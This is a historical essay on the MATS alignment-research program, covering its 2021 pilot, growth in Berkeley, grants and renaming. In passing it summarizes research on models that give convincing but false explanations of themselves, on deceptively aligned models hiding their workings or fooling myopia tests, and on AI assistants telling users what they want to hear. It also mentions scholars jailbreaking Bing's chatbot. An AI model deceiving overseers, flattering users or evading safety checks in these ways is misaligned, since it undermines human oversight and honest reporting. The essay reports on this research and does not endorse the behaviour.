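Kidd's post, *Introduction to inaccessible information* (Kidd, 2021), is a good example of what the trial required. It is based on an essay by Christiano about a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. The developers can check these predictions against what Alice actually says. To predict well, the model might form a detailed picture of her thoughts, but the developers cannot check its answers about what she is thinking, so they cannot easily train it to answer truthfully. Christiano called such knowledge "inaccessible" and thought it might be central to the alignment problem.

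Kidd defined inaccessible information roughly as any information in a model that an outsider cannot reliably learn, and worked through how ordinary training might produce it. People might train a model to explain its own outputs by rewarding the explanations that convince them. If they cannot tell a true explanation from a convincing false one, they will reward both, and the model may learn to give the most convincing explanation whether or not it is true.

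This can happen when people can't check an explanation directly and have no trusted second model to check it with. A second model can sometimes help. For example, people might test a long-term hurricane forecaster by extrapolating from a short-term weather model they already trust.

Training might even favor the dishonest approach. A model that can already produce convincing explanations needs only the short rule of saying whatever is most convincing to be dishonest. To be honest, it also needs a way to translate its internal workings into words, so a training process that prefers simple rules would lean toward dishonesty. Training might also favor dishonesty because the truth can sound wrong. Kidd imagined a model that predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because he refuses it every third day, and today is one of those days. People might prefer the false explanation that Bob refuses ice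 cream on cold days, and today is cold.

Kidd added two other ways that information could become inaccessible. A deceptively aligned model might hide its workings on purpose, and an honest model might have concepts that people lack. For example, if exotic nanobots had made Alice ill and people didn't know such things existed, a model trained to imitate human answers might say only that Alice was sick.

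Later in the post, Kidd went further beyond summary. He argued that solving this problem would be enough to solve a large part of alignment for AI built with current methods, but that it was debatable whether anyone had to solve it. Developers might instead find a simple, checkable property that made a model safe. One candidate was myopia, which means caring only about immediate results. Kidd worried that such a check might give only, say, 99% confidence, when the stakes called for the strongest possible guarantee.

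Kidd also applied the argument to a new project at MIRI, where Hubinger worked. MIRI wanted to collect human-written explanations for the choices of an AI "dungeon master", the narrator of a role-playing game, and train a model to explain itself in the same way. Kidd thought the model's explanations might not be true, because it might treat its human readers as players in another story, in which they pretended to be AI inspectors.

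One reader objected that the examples felt like a cheat, because Kidd had named the nanobots, and nobody could name knowledge that really did not fit into human ways of thinking. The reader thought the first step should be to design a system that represented what people want at all. Kidd replied that a system forced to think in human terms might lose out to one free to use alien concepts, but added, "I'm very new to this field."

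Kidd then suggested that researchers could either train a finished AI to explain itself or build one whose workings people could inspect from the start. The reader saw no sharp line between the two, since adding an "explaining module" to an existing AI and training it further is much like including the module in the original design. The objection seems right, and it weakens Kidd's distinction. Another reader asked whether a model could fool a test for myopia.

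The post mostly arranges other people's ideas clearly, largely in Hubinger's vocabulary, and adds a few of Kidd's own arguments. It is a respectable result for someone who had spent about 60 hours on the trial, including all the reading. It did not settle any question in alignment research, which the trial did not require.

### From ten or fifteen people to five

Kidd recalled on the Into AI Safety podcast that the pilot "ended up being five different individuals", all of whom came from the Cambridge course and did two-month research projects. The plan had been for 10 to 15 posts, one from each participant. The two numbers are consistent if the posts were part of the trial and the five people were those who went on to the research stage. In that case, about 10 to 15 people probably reached the end of the trial, and between a third and a half of them continued.

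The five were probably not the same people as the authors in the table, though the numbers match. In February 2022 Vivek Hebbar, who is not in the table, published *How complex are myopic imitators* (Hebbar, 2022), also under Hubinger's guidance as part of MATS. Judging by its date and subject, it probably came from the research stage. Kidd is the only one of the five whose place can be confirmed. Kidd's post has the second-lowest score in the table, so if the order was similar at the time, who continued did not depend on readers' votes.

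It is also unclear how many people Hubinger turned down. Some may have left because they had other plans, and one mentor could not have closely supervised many more than five people anyway.

Hebbar's post, one example of the research, compared the complexity of myopic imitators and deceptively aligned models. A myopic imitator copies a process that plans ahead, such as a person, without considering the consequences of its own actions. This might make it safer than an AI that pursues long-term goals. But machine learning tends to find simple solutions, so if a deceptively aligned model were simpler and performed equally well in training, developers might get it by default. Hebbar relied on a strong assumption, similar to measuring each model by the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

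Hebbar put part of the analysis in a separate document. The post received one comment, from a reader who planned to look at the document within the week but thought that splitting the work had made it much less accessible. Two months is a short time to develop original theory, and such a small audience offered little help in judging the result.

In December 2021 the organizers promised a post on what they had learned from the trial and offered to write about how they created the program. Neither appears on LessWrong's list. The organizers, Hubinger and their funder therefore seem to have relied mostly on their own judgment in deciding to run a second round.

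### How a participant took over

Kidd had done a PhD in physics in Australia and had run a university effective altruism group there for three or four years. During the pilot, Kidd visited Berkeley, met the organizers and gave them recommendations for running the program. In response, they invited Kidd to help run the next one.

The pilot was meant to produce theorists, but it also produced Kidd, who went on to run MATS. Kidd, Warlop and ozhang (2022) announced the second cohort in late April, less than five months after Kidd's post on inaccessible information. (Zhang's username on LessWrong is ozhang.) Kidd was in charge of choosing that cohort's mentors, in a first professional job managing people, and later said that research had involved too little contact with people.

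Zhang left during 2022 to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The LessWrong post announcing the winter cohort that October lists Kidd, Warlop and Christian Smith as its authors. Smith still leads MATS with Kidd. Kidd remembers Warlop staying on to help run one program after the pilot. Warlop's name is on both announcements, so that program was either the summer or the winter one, and Warlop left roughly a year after the pilot began, or a little later.

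MATS lost its founders almost as soon as it started. It survived partly because Kidd, one of its first few participants, had years of experience running a group and wanted to run the program. The organizers deserve some credit for noticing this, but they were also lucky, since they had selected Kidd for an interest in alignment theory rather than for this experience.

### How much of the pilot came from Stanford

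Zhang, a Stanford student, had the clearest tie to the university. It is unclear whether Warlop studied or worked there. Hubinger worked at MIRI and had no known position at Stanford. Kidd came from Australia. No published account connects the other participants to Stanford, though little is known about most of them. The organizers recruited through a course in Cambridge, so there was no particular reason for the participants to include Stanford students.

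SERI gave the program its name and, through Zhang, experience from the 2021 SERI internship. SERI's two faculty directors, Luby and Edwards, do not seem to have taken part. BERI handled the money from Open Philanthropy. Kidd and Hebbar both credited SERI incorrectly as the "Stanford Existential Risks Institute" instead of "Initiative".

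## The move to Berkeley and growth to sixty scholars, 2022–2023

MATS ran its second cohort in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 2022. The pilot had ended with five scholars. The second cohort had 31, the third, in winter 2022–23, had 58, and the fourth, in summer 2023, had 60. In all three, scholars started online, and most then spent about two months together in Berkeley.

### Why Berkeley

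Many of the researchers the organizers wanted as mentors worked in or near Berkeley. MIRI, where Hubinger worked, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's nonprofit, were both in the city. OpenAI was across the bay in San Francisco. Some mentors were based elsewhere, including Stuart Armstrong, who lived in England.

Berkeley also affected who became a mentor. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he mostly picked researchers whose writing had influenced him during the pilot, or who were around the Lightcone offices, where he was spending time in early 2022. This later seemed to him a very arbitrary way to help decide the future of AI safety.

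The Lightcone offices were a shared workspace in Berkeley for people concerned with existential risk, effective altruism and related subjects. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened them in August 2021. Lightcone (2023) estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices and that rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone helped MATS without charge, and one Lightcone staff member spent a couple of weeks adding and furnishing a second floor for the scholars.

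Lightcone also introduced Kidd to people through Icecone, a workshop it ran during the winter of the pilot. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that without it he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow.

SERI also argued in its announcement that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that scholars who shared housing and offices would help each other develop new ideas. The organizers had provided an office and housing during the pilot and called the results promising, but did not describe them.

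### What people learn by being there

Kidd later gave a fuller version of this argument on the podcast. He said that people who work in shared offices like Lightcone's hear things that researchers tell their friends but would not write on a blog, such as honest opinions of some safety work that would look bad in public. He thought moving to the Bay Area was "just a no-brainer" for anyone in the US who wanted a technical safety job, and compared it to actors moving to Los Angeles.

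He also argued that bringing people together in person allows far more conversations. At a career fair for a remote program with 300 participants, he could have at most 300 conversations. If those 300 people came to the Bay Area and each met 1,000 others, there could be 300,000. But nobody meets close to 1,000 people. For a retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort, MATS staff asked scholars how many professionals in the field they would feel comfortable contacting for advice (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). Over two months in Berkeley, the median number rose by 4.5. A few good contacts can change a career, but a well-run remote program might also provide four or five.

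Scholars that summer also rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones on a ten-point scale. The staff noted that the difference may only reflect which speakers live nearby. One scholar would otherwise have worked remotely with the same mentor, and expected to be "doing the same thing but in a much worse environment".

The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, lives in Colorado, and he raised the problem of people who cannot or do not want to move. He said the field convinces many people that AI risk is urgent, but then gives much of its support to those who will come to the Bay Area. Kidd replied that someone could visit for about three months, get much of the benefit, and then go home and start a local group. He added that there were good remote programs, and that many MATS scholars went on to mentor in them. MATS itself had always allowed remote participants, he said, and would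 pay for them to fly in for a week. He conceded that remote programs could not fully replace being there, because experienced researchers would have to give up a lot of time to take part.

This answer is reasonable for people who can leave home for a season, but less so for people whose jobs or families keep them where they are. Few scholars could take part remotely at first. For winter 2022–23, SERI (2022) said only that it might offer the program online to "exceptional applicants", and in summer 2023 ten of the 60 scholars were remote. Moving also didn't guarantee a job. Kidd recalled that everyone came to the Bay Area in summer 2022 and very few found work there.

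Some people also thought Berkeley was bad for research. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, wrote in October 2022 that many people in alignment found it hard to think clearly in the social environment there, and that many said their ideas improved once they got away. He did not know whether their work had actually improved. The evidence on both sides is mostly people's impressions. Two months in Berkeley probably helped newcomers who knew nobody, but that does not mean established researchers should live there.

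### The summer 2022 program

The pilot had recruited from a single course, but anyone could apply for the second cohort. SERI looked for applicants who knew about as much as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals, had some technical research experience and strongly wanted a career in alignment. Each mentor wrote enough questions to identify people they would be happy to supervise, and applicants answered a separate set for each mentor they applied to. MATS accepted 33% of applicants, according to Kidd's 2025 post.

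The announcement set out three stages. From 6 June to 1 July, scholars would spend about 10 hours a week on online reading and discussion about one research agenda. From 4 to 15 July, they would do a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor to see whether the two suited each other. If the sprint went well, they would go to Berkeley for eight weeks, from 25 July to 16 September. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists the online part as five weeks rather than six, so the organizers may have changed the timetable slightly.

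Scholars received $6,000 for finishing the online stages and $16,000 at the end of the program. The program also covered their housing, office space and other expenses. The $16,000 comes to $50 an hour for eight 40-hour weeks. SERI's first summer fellows had received $7,500 for ten weeks. MATS later said its grants were well above comparable academic pay but much less than most of its scholars could earn as interns in industry.

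The second cohort had seven mentors, so applicants no longer depended on Hubinger's judgment alone.

Christian Smith joined MATS in June 2022, the month the reading stage began, according to *Christian Smith*, an entry in The Org's online staff directory. The entry also lists earlier jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism and at SLAC, a national laboratory that Stanford runs. Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and done research at CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to MATS's own biography, also titled *Christian Smith*. After Zhang left, Smith was the organizer with the clearest tie to Stanford, but as a former student, and neither biography mentions earlier work for SERI.

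### The theory of change and its premises

SERI published a "theory of change" for MATS, an explanation of how the program was supposed to produce good alignment research. It began with the claim that the field was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning researchers did not yet agree on its basic concepts and methods. Since nobody knew which research agenda would work, MATS would support several so that they would not all fail together.

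Simple arithmetic supports this. If six agendas each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If all six depend on the same assumption, it may be only 10%. MATS's agendas were probably less independent than their number suggests, because Kidd had found the first mentors through his own reading and the people around one office. Kidd also said that in the early years Open Philanthropy's grant managers talked a lot with MATS about the kinds of research they wanted to support.

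By summer 2023 the mentors represented a dozen agendas, but the final projects were less varied than that suggests. A third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers. These may well have been the best areas to work in.

The second premise was that mentors' time was the main limit. MATS therefore gave mentors a lot of freedom in how they ran things and let them leave whenever they liked. Scholars usually met their mentor for only an hour or two a week, and 55% of those surveyed in 2023 doubted their mentor would give them more time if they asked. But Rocket and colleagues report that a shortage of money limited the number of scholars that summer. One mentor with open places took nobody because no applicant met their standard. So mentor time was often scarce, but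 more of it would not always have produced more scholars.

SERI also said that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". A weak scholar takes hours that a mentor could have spent on someone else. However, the staff also believed that most of MATS's impact came from a few exceptional people, which makes rejecting one of them a serious mistake. If an exceptional scholar does 20 times as much good as a weak one does harm, a candidate with a 10% chance of being exceptional and a 90% chance of being weak is worth accepting, since the expected benefit is 2 and the expected harm is 0.9.

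The rule makes more sense if there is a better candidate for every place. But then MATS only has to rank the applicants well, and it matters little which kind of error is worse in general. Rejected applicants could also apply again six months later, which made a wrong rejection less harmful.

Kidd has since said that MATS rarely rejects people who are really good. This is hard to check because MATS learns far more about the people it accepts than about those it rejects. But the staff did conclude that they had accepted some scholars in summer 2023 who were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that they could have identified these scholars with better application questions.

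The last premise was that many potential researchers had enough talent but lacked contacts, peers, money or the willingness to take a career risk. MATS could provide contacts, peers and money, and a stipend made the risk smaller. This is probably the strongest part of the theory. SERI had hoped that scholars would go on to mentor others, and Vivek Hebbar, whom Hubinger had guided in early 2022, was a MATS mentor by the following winter.

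### Winter 2022–23

The third cohort had more than twice as many mentors as the second, but fewer scholars for each of them.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor | Online stage | Berkeley stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 5 or 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |

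Mentors would choose the scholars' first research directions, but SERI expected scholars to become more independent as the program went on. It also offered some of them a two-month extension, possibly in London. The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate charity, now paid the stipends, which stayed the same.

With this cohort, MATS introduced Scholar Support, a team of staff who coached scholars on their research, productivity and careers. Mentors helped decide who could stay on after the program and sometimes advised outside funders, so a scholar who was stuck might not want to tell them. Scholar Support was therefore separate from the mentors, and it did not pass on what it heard to the people who evaluated scholars. It also dealt with problems that mentors had no time for.

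Scholars organized many activities themselves, including study groups on linear algebra and interpretability. SERI MATS (2023) also mentions office activities such as meeting to "jailbreak" Microsoft's Bing chatbot (trick it into ignoring its rules).

MATS's *Winter 2023* credits the cohort with several well-known papers. In one, scholars Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini worked with their mentor Alex Turner and others on a way to steer a language model without retraining it. They gave the model two opposite prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations (the numbers the network computes internally) for each. They then subtracted one set from the other and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. This could turn negative text positive and needed only one pair of prompts. By 2026 the paper had 475 citations.

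Another paper, with 757 citations, showed that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. But only one of its 19 authors, Meg Tong, is listed as a MATS scholar, so the citation count is a poor measure of how much MATS contributed. Two other members of the cohort founded research organizations. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland started Timaeus.

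These papers also show how far MATS had moved from the theory in its name. Bilal Chughtai, a scholar from the summer 2022 cohort, worked with Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan to test experimentally an idea similar to the one in McDougall's pilot essay, that different minds form the same concepts. They trained small neural networks of different designs on a problem from abstract algebra and worked out how each one solved it. The networks all used the same family of methods, but the version each network learned was arbitrary.

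### What the summer 2023 retrospective found

MATS accepted 69 of the 461 people who applied to its fourth cohort, or about 15%. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from zero to 31%. Some application tasks were long. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on an open problem in interpretability. Another task was to build a set of questions that chatbots would probably give friendly but incorrect answers to, and then test models on it.

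All 69 started the month of online training, which included a course called Alignment 201. About a quarter attended none of its four discussions, often because their mentor had set other reading, and about 15% attended all four. Nine did not continue to the research stage. Most of them had applied to two mentors who had warned that they would choose again after a research sprint at the end of the month.

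Of the 60 who continued, 37% had a bachelor's degree or less, 40% had or were working on a master's degree, and 23% had or were working on a PhD. About 30% were students at the time. The cohort was therefore older and more qualified than the participants in SERI's summer program, which had started with undergraduates.

The staff asked scholars what they might have done that summer without MATS, and allowed more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% that they would have studied on their own, and 41% that they would have worked at a technology company. One expected to have supported research to make AI more capable. MATS does not seem to have brought most of these people into the field, since so many were already planning to study or do research. It gave them a mentor, colleagues and more structure. In an optional survey that only 17 of the 60 scholars answered,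 nine said they would otherwise have spent their time somewhat less usefully, and eight said much less usefully.

Scholars rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, and 61% said at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. The others got more from their peers, the wider Berkeley community or the staff.

The mentors were positive too. Their support for scholars continuing their research averaged 8.1, and 94% of scholars received at least a 7. One reader of the retrospective objected that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores. Kidd replied that the result was still good because 28% of scholars had received a 9 and 18% a 10. One mentor said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about.

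The mentors' ratings of technical skill are harder to believe. On that scale, 5 meant average for a researcher in the area and 10 meant world class, and the scholars averaged 7.0. The high average is probably partly because the scholars were already better than the typical researcher in their specialty and partly because the mentors were generous. The staff warned that mentors had different standards and that some had not responded.

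Extreme answers could also make averages misleading. When the staff asked scholars how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as Scholar Support's coaching, the average answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One scholar said $40,000 and confirmed it was not a typo. If about 30 people answered, as the figures for a similar question imply, that one answer accounts for over a third of the average. Another scholar reported that the number of professionals they could contact had risen from 0 to 999, explaining that they now felt able to message anyone. The staff left that answer out of their charts.

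A more basic weakness is that most of these numbers are scholars' own assessments of their progress. Scholars gave themselves 7.2 out of 10 for improvement in technical skills "compared to my counterfactual summer", which required them to imagine what they would have learned elsewhere. They had also just spent two months working hard with people they liked, and would naturally want to think it had been worthwhile. There was no comparison group. The staff said it was too early to judge the effect on careers and planned a later study of alumni.

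By the end of the program, more scholars than before saw their publication record and software engineering skills as obstacles to a career in alignment, and 75% named publications. This may be because they had learned what employers wanted. The result also shows that two months is rarely long enough to finish a paper.

The extension was meant to help with that. Thirty-three scholars applied to continue for about four months, and MATS accepted 25. Sixteen went to the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office Smith had co-founded. Seven worked remotely, and only two stayed in Berkeley. Scholars could enter the US for the program for 90 or 180 days, depending on their visa status, which may be one reason most of them went to London.

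For the next cohort, the staff hired an outside company to test applicants' programming and planned 12 to 16 seminars, down from 23, which had been poorly attended. Scholar Support would start telling mentors about scholars' progress, with the scholars' consent, because the staff now suspected that the drawbacks of strict confidentiality had outweighed its benefits.

### The warning against growing too fast

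While MATS was expanding, some people in AI safety thought the field should not grow this quickly. In 2022 a memo circulated that argued against "mass movement building". As Kidd recalled, its main argument was that weaker recruits would dilute the field and publish bad ideas, which the public might then take up. He disagreed with some of this, but he worried about founder effects, where the research directions a young field emphasizes early can shape it for a long time. Once MATS had funding for 60 scholars, he thought choosing the wrong mentors could do serious harm, and he started to consult experts about the choice.

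Lightcone came to share the doubts about growth. In January 2023 it decided to close its offices, and it closed them in March, a month after the winter cohort ended. Habryka had been losing confidence in the community that the offices served, and he lost more after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major effective altruist donor. He now thought that helping the community grow might be harmful. His colleague Ben Pace used MATS as an example. Many scholars had come for two and a half months, and Pace thought it would have been better to get to know people at a four-day workshop and then invest in fewer of them.

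The summer 2023 scholars worked in a different Berkeley office, next to Constellation, another AI safety workspace. MATS still rented buildings from Lightcone, but this time it paid well over $100,000 for two months.

MATS replied to the critics in May 2023 with *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. It accepted that the concerns were "real and important" and answered three of them.

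The first was that there would not be enough jobs. MATS pointed out that three alumni had already started teams or organizations that hired others, and it expected more employers and funders to enter the field. Alumni who went back to universities or industry could still do useful work there. This argument depended partly on the field's future growth. The announcement for the winter cohort had suggested that scholars might later apply to the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in the first week of their training.

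The second concern was that MATS would train people who went on to make AI more powerful. MATS replied that most of its scholars would have worked in machine learning anyway, that it advertised mainly to people already worried about AI risk, and that its hard application and modest pay discouraged others. It also estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical "capabilities" researchers, because much capabilities work is irrelevant and safety has more easy problems left.

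At the estimated ratio of five to one, the benefit and harm from a cohort of 60 would balance if ten members went to work on safety and 50 on capabilities. MATS thought it very unlikely that even one to five per cohort would work on capabilities, so by its own estimate there was hardly any risk. But the ratio compares typical researchers, and MATS also believed that a few exceptional people have most of the impact. If that is right, one exceptional scholar who moved to capabilities could do much more damage than the estimate implies. By 2025 Kidd put the share of alumni working on capabilities at leading AI companies at about 2%. That is reassuring, though the dispute is partly about whether safety work at those companies also helps the companies.

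The third concern was that scholars would adopt their mentors' opinions. MATS told them to "download but don't defer", invited speakers who disagreed with each other, and housed scholars with people from other research groups. Every scholar had to write a plan explaining which danger their research addressed and how it would help. In summer 2023, about a quarter of scholars said they had total control over their research direction, and another quarter worked on a project that their mentor had assigned or listed. The plans scored 74 out of 100 on average and lost the most points on explaining the danger and how the research would reduce it, the parts that required scholars to think for themselves about why their work mattered. Some scholars had neglected the plan because they did not need it for the extension, so the scores may be a little unfair.

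This reply barely addresses dilution, since a program can teach people to think independently and still admit too many weak researchers. Kidd returned to the subject in 2025 and wrote that he did not really understand the worry. He argued that if outreach attracted weaker people, funders and programs like MATS could keep their standards high, and funders could slow the field down if necessary. One critic answered that people who have built an identity around a field do not just leave when it rejects them, but learn to look like good candidates, which makes selection harder for everyone.

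MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 15% in a year because many more people applied. This doesn't show that the scholars became stronger, since the new applicants may have been better or worse than the earlier ones. One person who took part in both the summer 2023 cohort and a much later one remembered more people in 2023 who had impressed them, and also more who were "very incompetent".

MATS stopped growing for a while after this, probably because of money rather than the warning. Its next cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to MATS (2024).

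## Grants, fiscal sponsors and legal separation, 2021–2024

Open Philanthropy was MATS's main funder while the program grew from five scholars to 60. Between November 2021 and June 2023, it recommended about $7.16 million for what it still described as SERI's program. None went to Stanford. Most went to two charities: BERI, which already handled stipends for SERI's summer fellows, and AI Safety Support, which Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn founded in Australia in 2020, according to CivicGraph, a directory of foundations. The rest went to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London.

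### The grants

The largest of these awards was $2,047,268 to BERI for the third cohort, recorded in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022). Conjecture received two grants for the London extensions. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) describes the first as paying for office space and operations, and *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* covers the second. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.37 million for MATS, but neither Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) nor the notice of a companion grant mentions SERI.

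| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | Pilot | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension, probably of the second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
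| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of the third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS, no longer under SERI's name | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | Open Philanthropy |

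The eight awards that name SERI total $7,160,557, and BERI received just over half of that. The two awards from November 2023 bring the total to $10,534,556.

SERI's own largest grant was the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave Stanford in January 2021, intended to last two years. Total awards for MATS passed that figure in October 2022, less than a year after the first MATS award. In November, awards for the third cohort alone came to more than twice the Stanford grant. All of SERI's grants from Open Philanthropy, including its first and two for summer fellowships, totaled only about $2.36 million by June 2022.

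New grants for MATS fell between its third and fourth cohorts. The third had 58 scholars and $3.59 million, not counting the London extension. The fourth, held in summer, had 60 scholars and $1.67 million. Some of the earlier money may have been left over, but MATS has said that a shortage of funds limited its size that summer. According to Manifund's *MATS Funding*, a fundraising page, each scholar cost about $35,000 before staff time. At that rate, 60 scholars would cost $2.1 million, over $400,000 more than the fourth cohort's new grants.

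In its call for applications for the next cohort, MATS asked for donations and offered a stipend of $12,000, down from about $22,000. One reader calculated that pay per week had fallen by 41%. The reply was that MATS had asked alumni how much they would need to take part, and that the median nonzero answer was "quite low". But half of those who gave a nonzero answer must have asked for at least the median, so this doesn't show that the lower stipend would be enough for most people. Kidd later reported on Manifund that donations had paid for another 8.5 scholars that winter, at $22,400 each.

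### What the sponsors did

A fiscal sponsor is legally responsible for the money it spends on a project. It can also employ the staff and file the tax returns, while the project's leaders run the program. BERI says it provides financial management, HR, grant administration and help with legal compliance.

BERI's tax filing for 2023 lists MATS as one of BERI's own programs, according to a summary by Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. BERI paid Christian Smith $137,700 that year as the program's director. BERI had 30 employees, but it wrote at the time that its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two, so most of the 30 must have worked for the projects it supported. MATS itself had eight full-time staff by about early 2024.

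AI Safety Support paid the scholars' stipends, at least from winter 2023–24. Its $732,631 grant for that cohort would cover 61 stipends of $12,000, close to the cohort's 63 scholars. Its grants for summer 2023 would have covered 56 stipends of $22,000, for a cohort of 60. So AI Safety Support seems to have mostly paid the scholars, while BERI paid for staff and other running costs. It is unclear why MATS wanted two charities for this, but AI Safety Support was used to such work. When it paused its own activities, it announced that the Australian charity would go on supporting several other projects.

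Conjecture provided the London office. Founders Pledge helped pay for MATS's work there through a 2023 grant of $881,000 to BERI, which was to be shared with two research groups at UC Berkeley. It is less clear who signed the leases in Berkeley, where MATS needed both offices and housing.

A sponsor like BERI was probably less useful for visas. In its April 2023 call, MATS told foreign scholars to apply for a B-1 business visa, or to use the visa waiver program if their country was in it. If the wait for a B-1 was too long, they could try applying in another country. A reader asked whether consulates would accept applications from nonresidents, and the organizers could not confirm that they would. Another applicant had an interview and was then told to submit documents for a J-1, the visa for exchange visitors. Only organizations approved by the State Department can issue the form required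 for a J-1. Stanford is one, so MATS might have benefited from a closer tie to the university.

### Why the money did not go through Stanford

Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, explains in *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* that some funders give only to public charities, which are slow and expensive to set up. Many projects use a fiscal sponsor for this reason, but it does not explain why MATS used BERI in 2021. Stanford could take charitable grants and had already accepted two from Open Philanthropy for SERI. Open Philanthropy also did not insist on an American charity, since it later funded MATS through an Australian charity and a company.

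The more likely reason is that BERI could spend the money more easily. BERI exists to help university groups with work that is, in its words, "difficult or impossible to accomplish through existing university administration channels". In January 2022, two months after Open Philanthropy's first grant for MATS, BERI surveyed the people it had helped. It reported that, by their estimates, 35% of the projects would not have happened without its help and another 54% would have taken more time or effort.

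These figures probably overstate how much most researchers need BERI. Only 28 of the 58 people it contacted replied, and it had deliberately chosen mostly people it had helped recently. People also tend to go to BERI because their university has made something hard. SERI's organizers were in that position, though, and one of them probably received the survey, since it went to at least one person from each of BERI's 14 university collaborations.

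SERI had also used BERI before MATS existed. Good Ventures lists the 2021 summer stipends as a grant to BERI, and Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* records another $333,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, early that year. The wiki marks that entry as needing attention, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right and the money was additional to the EA Forum's figures, Open Philanthropy provided less of SERI's early funding than the 90% those figures imply.

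SERI kept using BERI for its own program after MATS moved to Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022) describes a $400,000 grant to BERI for that summer's fellows. Sending MATS's money to BERI was therefore SERI's normal practice, not a sign that the organizers already planned to leave Stanford.

Neither the organizers nor Open Philanthropy seem to have explained the choice for MATS in particular, but the program would have been awkward for Stanford to administer. Most of its scholars had no position at Stanford, and it needed housing and offices in another city, about 40 miles away. It also had little time to spend its money. The pilot began around late October 2021 and its grant is dated November, while the third and fourth cohorts' grants each came in the month training began. A university that took two months to approve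 a new kind of payment would have missed much of the program. These are inferences from dates and places, and an organization may know it will be funded before the award date.

One respondent to BERI's survey complained that after leaving an organization they no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to find another provider. If BERI also required an affiliation for the pilot, a student and a few recent graduates may have been able to use BERI only because they were part of SERI.

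### What Stanford contributed

Apart from Zhang's time, there is little sign that Stanford contributed anything to MATS. None of Open Philanthropy's notices mentions money from the university, but this is weak evidence because a notice about an outside grant would not normally list the university's own spending. The tax filing is better evidence because it shows that BERI was paying the program's director in 2023. Cause IQ's summary also lists Stanford, separately from MATS, among the universities whose research groups BERI helped.

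Some small contributions, such as a meeting room or an hour of a faculty member's advice, could easily have gone unrecorded. It is unclear who paid the organizers during the pilot. MATS's official biography, *Ryan Kidd*, mentions independent alignment research "for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative", which probably refers to the pilot, but does not describe Kidd as a member of Stanford's staff.

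By 2023, MATS had Stanford's name but was legally a program of BERI, so it had to separate from BERI, not Stanford, when it became an independent organization.

### How the name changed

The organizers dropped the university's name gradually. In April 2022, MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* presented the program simply as SERI's, as did MATS's call for the winter cohort that October. By April 2023, MATS was calling itself a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, with support from Conjecture and AI Safety Support. Applicants still applied to "SERI MATS", and the fourth cohort's grant notice from that June is titled *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0*.

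When applications for the next cohort opened on 20 October 2023, the program was called "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". The name therefore changed between April and October, probably after June. That December, the staff used "formerly SERI MATS" in their retrospective on the summer.

Open Philanthropy's grant notices changed at about the same time. In June 2023, it described its grants to BERI and AI Safety Support as supporting each charity's collaboration with SERI. In November, it described the two charities as collaborating with each other.

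The full name also changed, from "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" to "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which made theory only one part of the program. This suited a program that had already moved toward experiments. Open Philanthropy had previously described the program's field as AI alignment, and in November 2023 it added interpretability and governance. On the Manifund page, MATS stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security".

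### A separate charity

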